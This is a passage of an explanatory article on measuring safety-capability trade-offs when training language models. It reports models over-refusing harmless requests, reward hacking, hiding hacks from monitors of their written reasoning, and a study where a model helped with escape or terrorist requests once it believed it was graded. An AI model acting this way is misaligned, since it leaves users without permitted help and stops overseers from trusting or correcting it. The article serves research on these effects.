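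The sum runs over prompts that can occur in both the safety data and the task data. *D̂*(*x*) is how often prompt *x* appears in the safety data, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*ₖₗ measures how much the desired answers in the two datasets differ. If a request is refused in the safety data but answered in the task data, no model can fit both datasets.

Suppose shared prompts make up 20% of the safety data and the divergence on each is 0.5. With *λ* at 0.3, the capability loss can be at most 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.03. With *λ* at 0.9, the limit is 0.09.

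These are upper limits, so the theorem allows a loss but doesn't prove that one will occur. Its firmest prediction is that if the datasets have no prompts in common, the limit is zero and the developer can give safety any weight without losing capability. This assumes that training finds the best solution and that the model is flexible enough to learn the right answer to every prompt separately. A real model's answers to one prompt affect its answers to similar ones, so losses that the theorem doesn't cover are still possible.

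Safety has its own limit, which shrinks as *λ* rises. This limit also depends on how closely the safety data resembles the data originally used to make the model safe. Outside developers often can't get the original data and have to use a substitute.

In the second strategy, the developer keeps the model's weights within a distance *ε* of their original values instead of using safety data. The safety loss can then rise by at most *ε* times a constant that measures how sensitive safety is to small changes in the weights. Chen and colleagues also give a formula for the model's guaranteed improvement at the task. The formula can hold only if *ε* is large enough, since a model can't improve if its weights can't change.

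In tests of both strategies on Llama-2-7B, the first gave better performance on the new task along with a higher safety loss as *λ* varied from 0.1 to 0.9. That direction was almost guaranteed, because when training finds the minimum of a weighted sum, putting more weight on one part can't improve the other. The size of the safety loss is more informative. It was smallest when the new task was editing code, which has little in common with the general questions in the safety data, and larger when the new task consisted of similar questions. The second strategy could preserve safety well, but the model learned less.

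The "safety" data in these experiments was Orca, a collection of general instructions on tasks such as summarising and reasoning. Chen and colleagues measured how well the model kept fitting Orca's answers, not whether it refused harmful requests. The results are reasonable evidence about how training on one dataset affects what a model learned from another, but much weaker evidence about safety. They don't establish a fundamental trade-off between safety and capability.

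### The same safety at different costs

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making Qwen3-8B resist jailbreaks. Both use latent adversarial training, which at each step alters the model's internal activity to push it towards a bad answer, then adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the right one.

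The older version trains on thousands of harmful requests. Merzouk and colleagues instead used 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and trained the model to disagree with them. They trained eight models to see how much the results varied. Both methods made attacks succeed far less often, but their effects on over-refusal were very different:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused |
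|---|---|
| Original | 53% |
| Trained on personality statements | 66% |
| Older method, at a similar attack success rate | 99% |

The newer method avoids most of the older method's extra refusals. An experimenter who had tested only the older method might have concluded that resisting jailbreaks requires refusing almost everything that looks suspicious. Merzouk and colleagues describe 66% as close to the original 53%, but 13 points is still a considerable increase.

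They also report almost no loss on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and truthfulness. This is partly because of how they chose which version to report. Ability began to fall after step 30 of training, so they stopped there and reported what they describe as the most robust point at which ability was statistically unaffected. Their result shows how much safety they could gain before ability fell, not that the method never reduces ability. The older method needed extra training on ordinary data to restore what it had damaged.

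The trade-off can also depend on the model, as SafeLoRA's different effects on Llama and Qwen models showed. SafeLoRA edits a model after its training has finished. It compares the weights of an aligned model with those of its unaligned predecessor, and uses the difference to adjust any new changes that seem to make the model less safe. Comparing versions with and without SafeLoRA is unusually well controlled because both come from the same training run, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference between them.

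### A side effect that a single score would miss

Developers often check for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened in a small training run, not part of any production model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts, or reward hacking, accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

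| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Judging by its solutions, the model was probably hacking more often and mentioning it less in its written reasoning. Measuring only the reasoning would have shown a 61% improvement.

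For every 100 hacks at the start, about 89 were mentioned in the reasoning and 11 were silent. If the total rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end, of which 80 were mentioned and 46 were silent. Mentioned hacks would then have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones quadrupled. Most of the 61% drop would have come from the model using fewer such terms when it did hack.

Google also had a comparable run, close to a control, in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise in hacking, because training can teach a model to exploit flawed tasks without any such penalty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise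 what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising "bad thoughts" didn't stop most misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intentions. It recommended against applying strong pressure of this kind to the reasoning of leading models.

Other training methods can have the opposite effect. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained models to admit when a hint in the prompt had influenced them, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. They then used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers that other kinds of hints pointed to. The models still exploited the hints but admitted it, so 6% of responses were undetected hacks, compared with 88% without the first stage. When the first stage instead trained models to ignore misleading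 hints, 99% of responses were undetected hacks.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for this side effect too. They measured how well another model could detect misbehaviour from the written reasoning, using a score that is highest when that model catches every case without false alarms. The score rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on the test of scheming and by smaller amounts on two other tests, so their safety training doesn't seem to have made the model better at hiding misbehaviour.

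### How far a result carries

Even a complete list of traits can miss a side effect that appears only in certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated much more on tasks that looked graded. In ordinary conversations, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. Testing refusal only in ordinary conversations would have missed this side effect. Experimenters should therefore run the same tests in more than one setting, including with and without signs of grading.

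Developers also rarely make one change at a time. Two kinds of safety training may each be harmless alone and costly together, so testing them separately isn't enough. The experimenter can train four versions, with neither change, only the first, only the second, and both. If *Y* is a trait's score in each version, the interaction is

$$Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{first}} - Y_{\text{second}} + Y_{\text{neither}}$$

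Suppose a model scores 60 in mathematics with neither change, 58 with the first, 59 with the second and 52 with both. If the separate losses of 2 and 1 points simply added up, the score with both would be 57, so the interaction is -5 points. With the same number of runs per version, the standard error of an interaction is √2 times that of a simple comparison between two versions, so detecting an effect of the same size takes twice as many runs of each version.

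Most outside researchers can afford such experiments only on small models, and the results may not hold for larger ones. When Merzouk and colleagues applied the settings they had chosen for Qwen3-8B to Llama 3, another 8-billion-parameter model, the older method was slightly better against some attacks. Because a ranking of methods can change between two models of the same size, a developer should repeat the experiment on its own model before relying on the result.

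A loss under one method doesn't prove that a constraint exists, because another method may avoid the loss. A convincing result without a loss is more decisive, since it shows that the model could gain that much safety without getting worse on the other traits measured. Further gains in safety might still cause losses.
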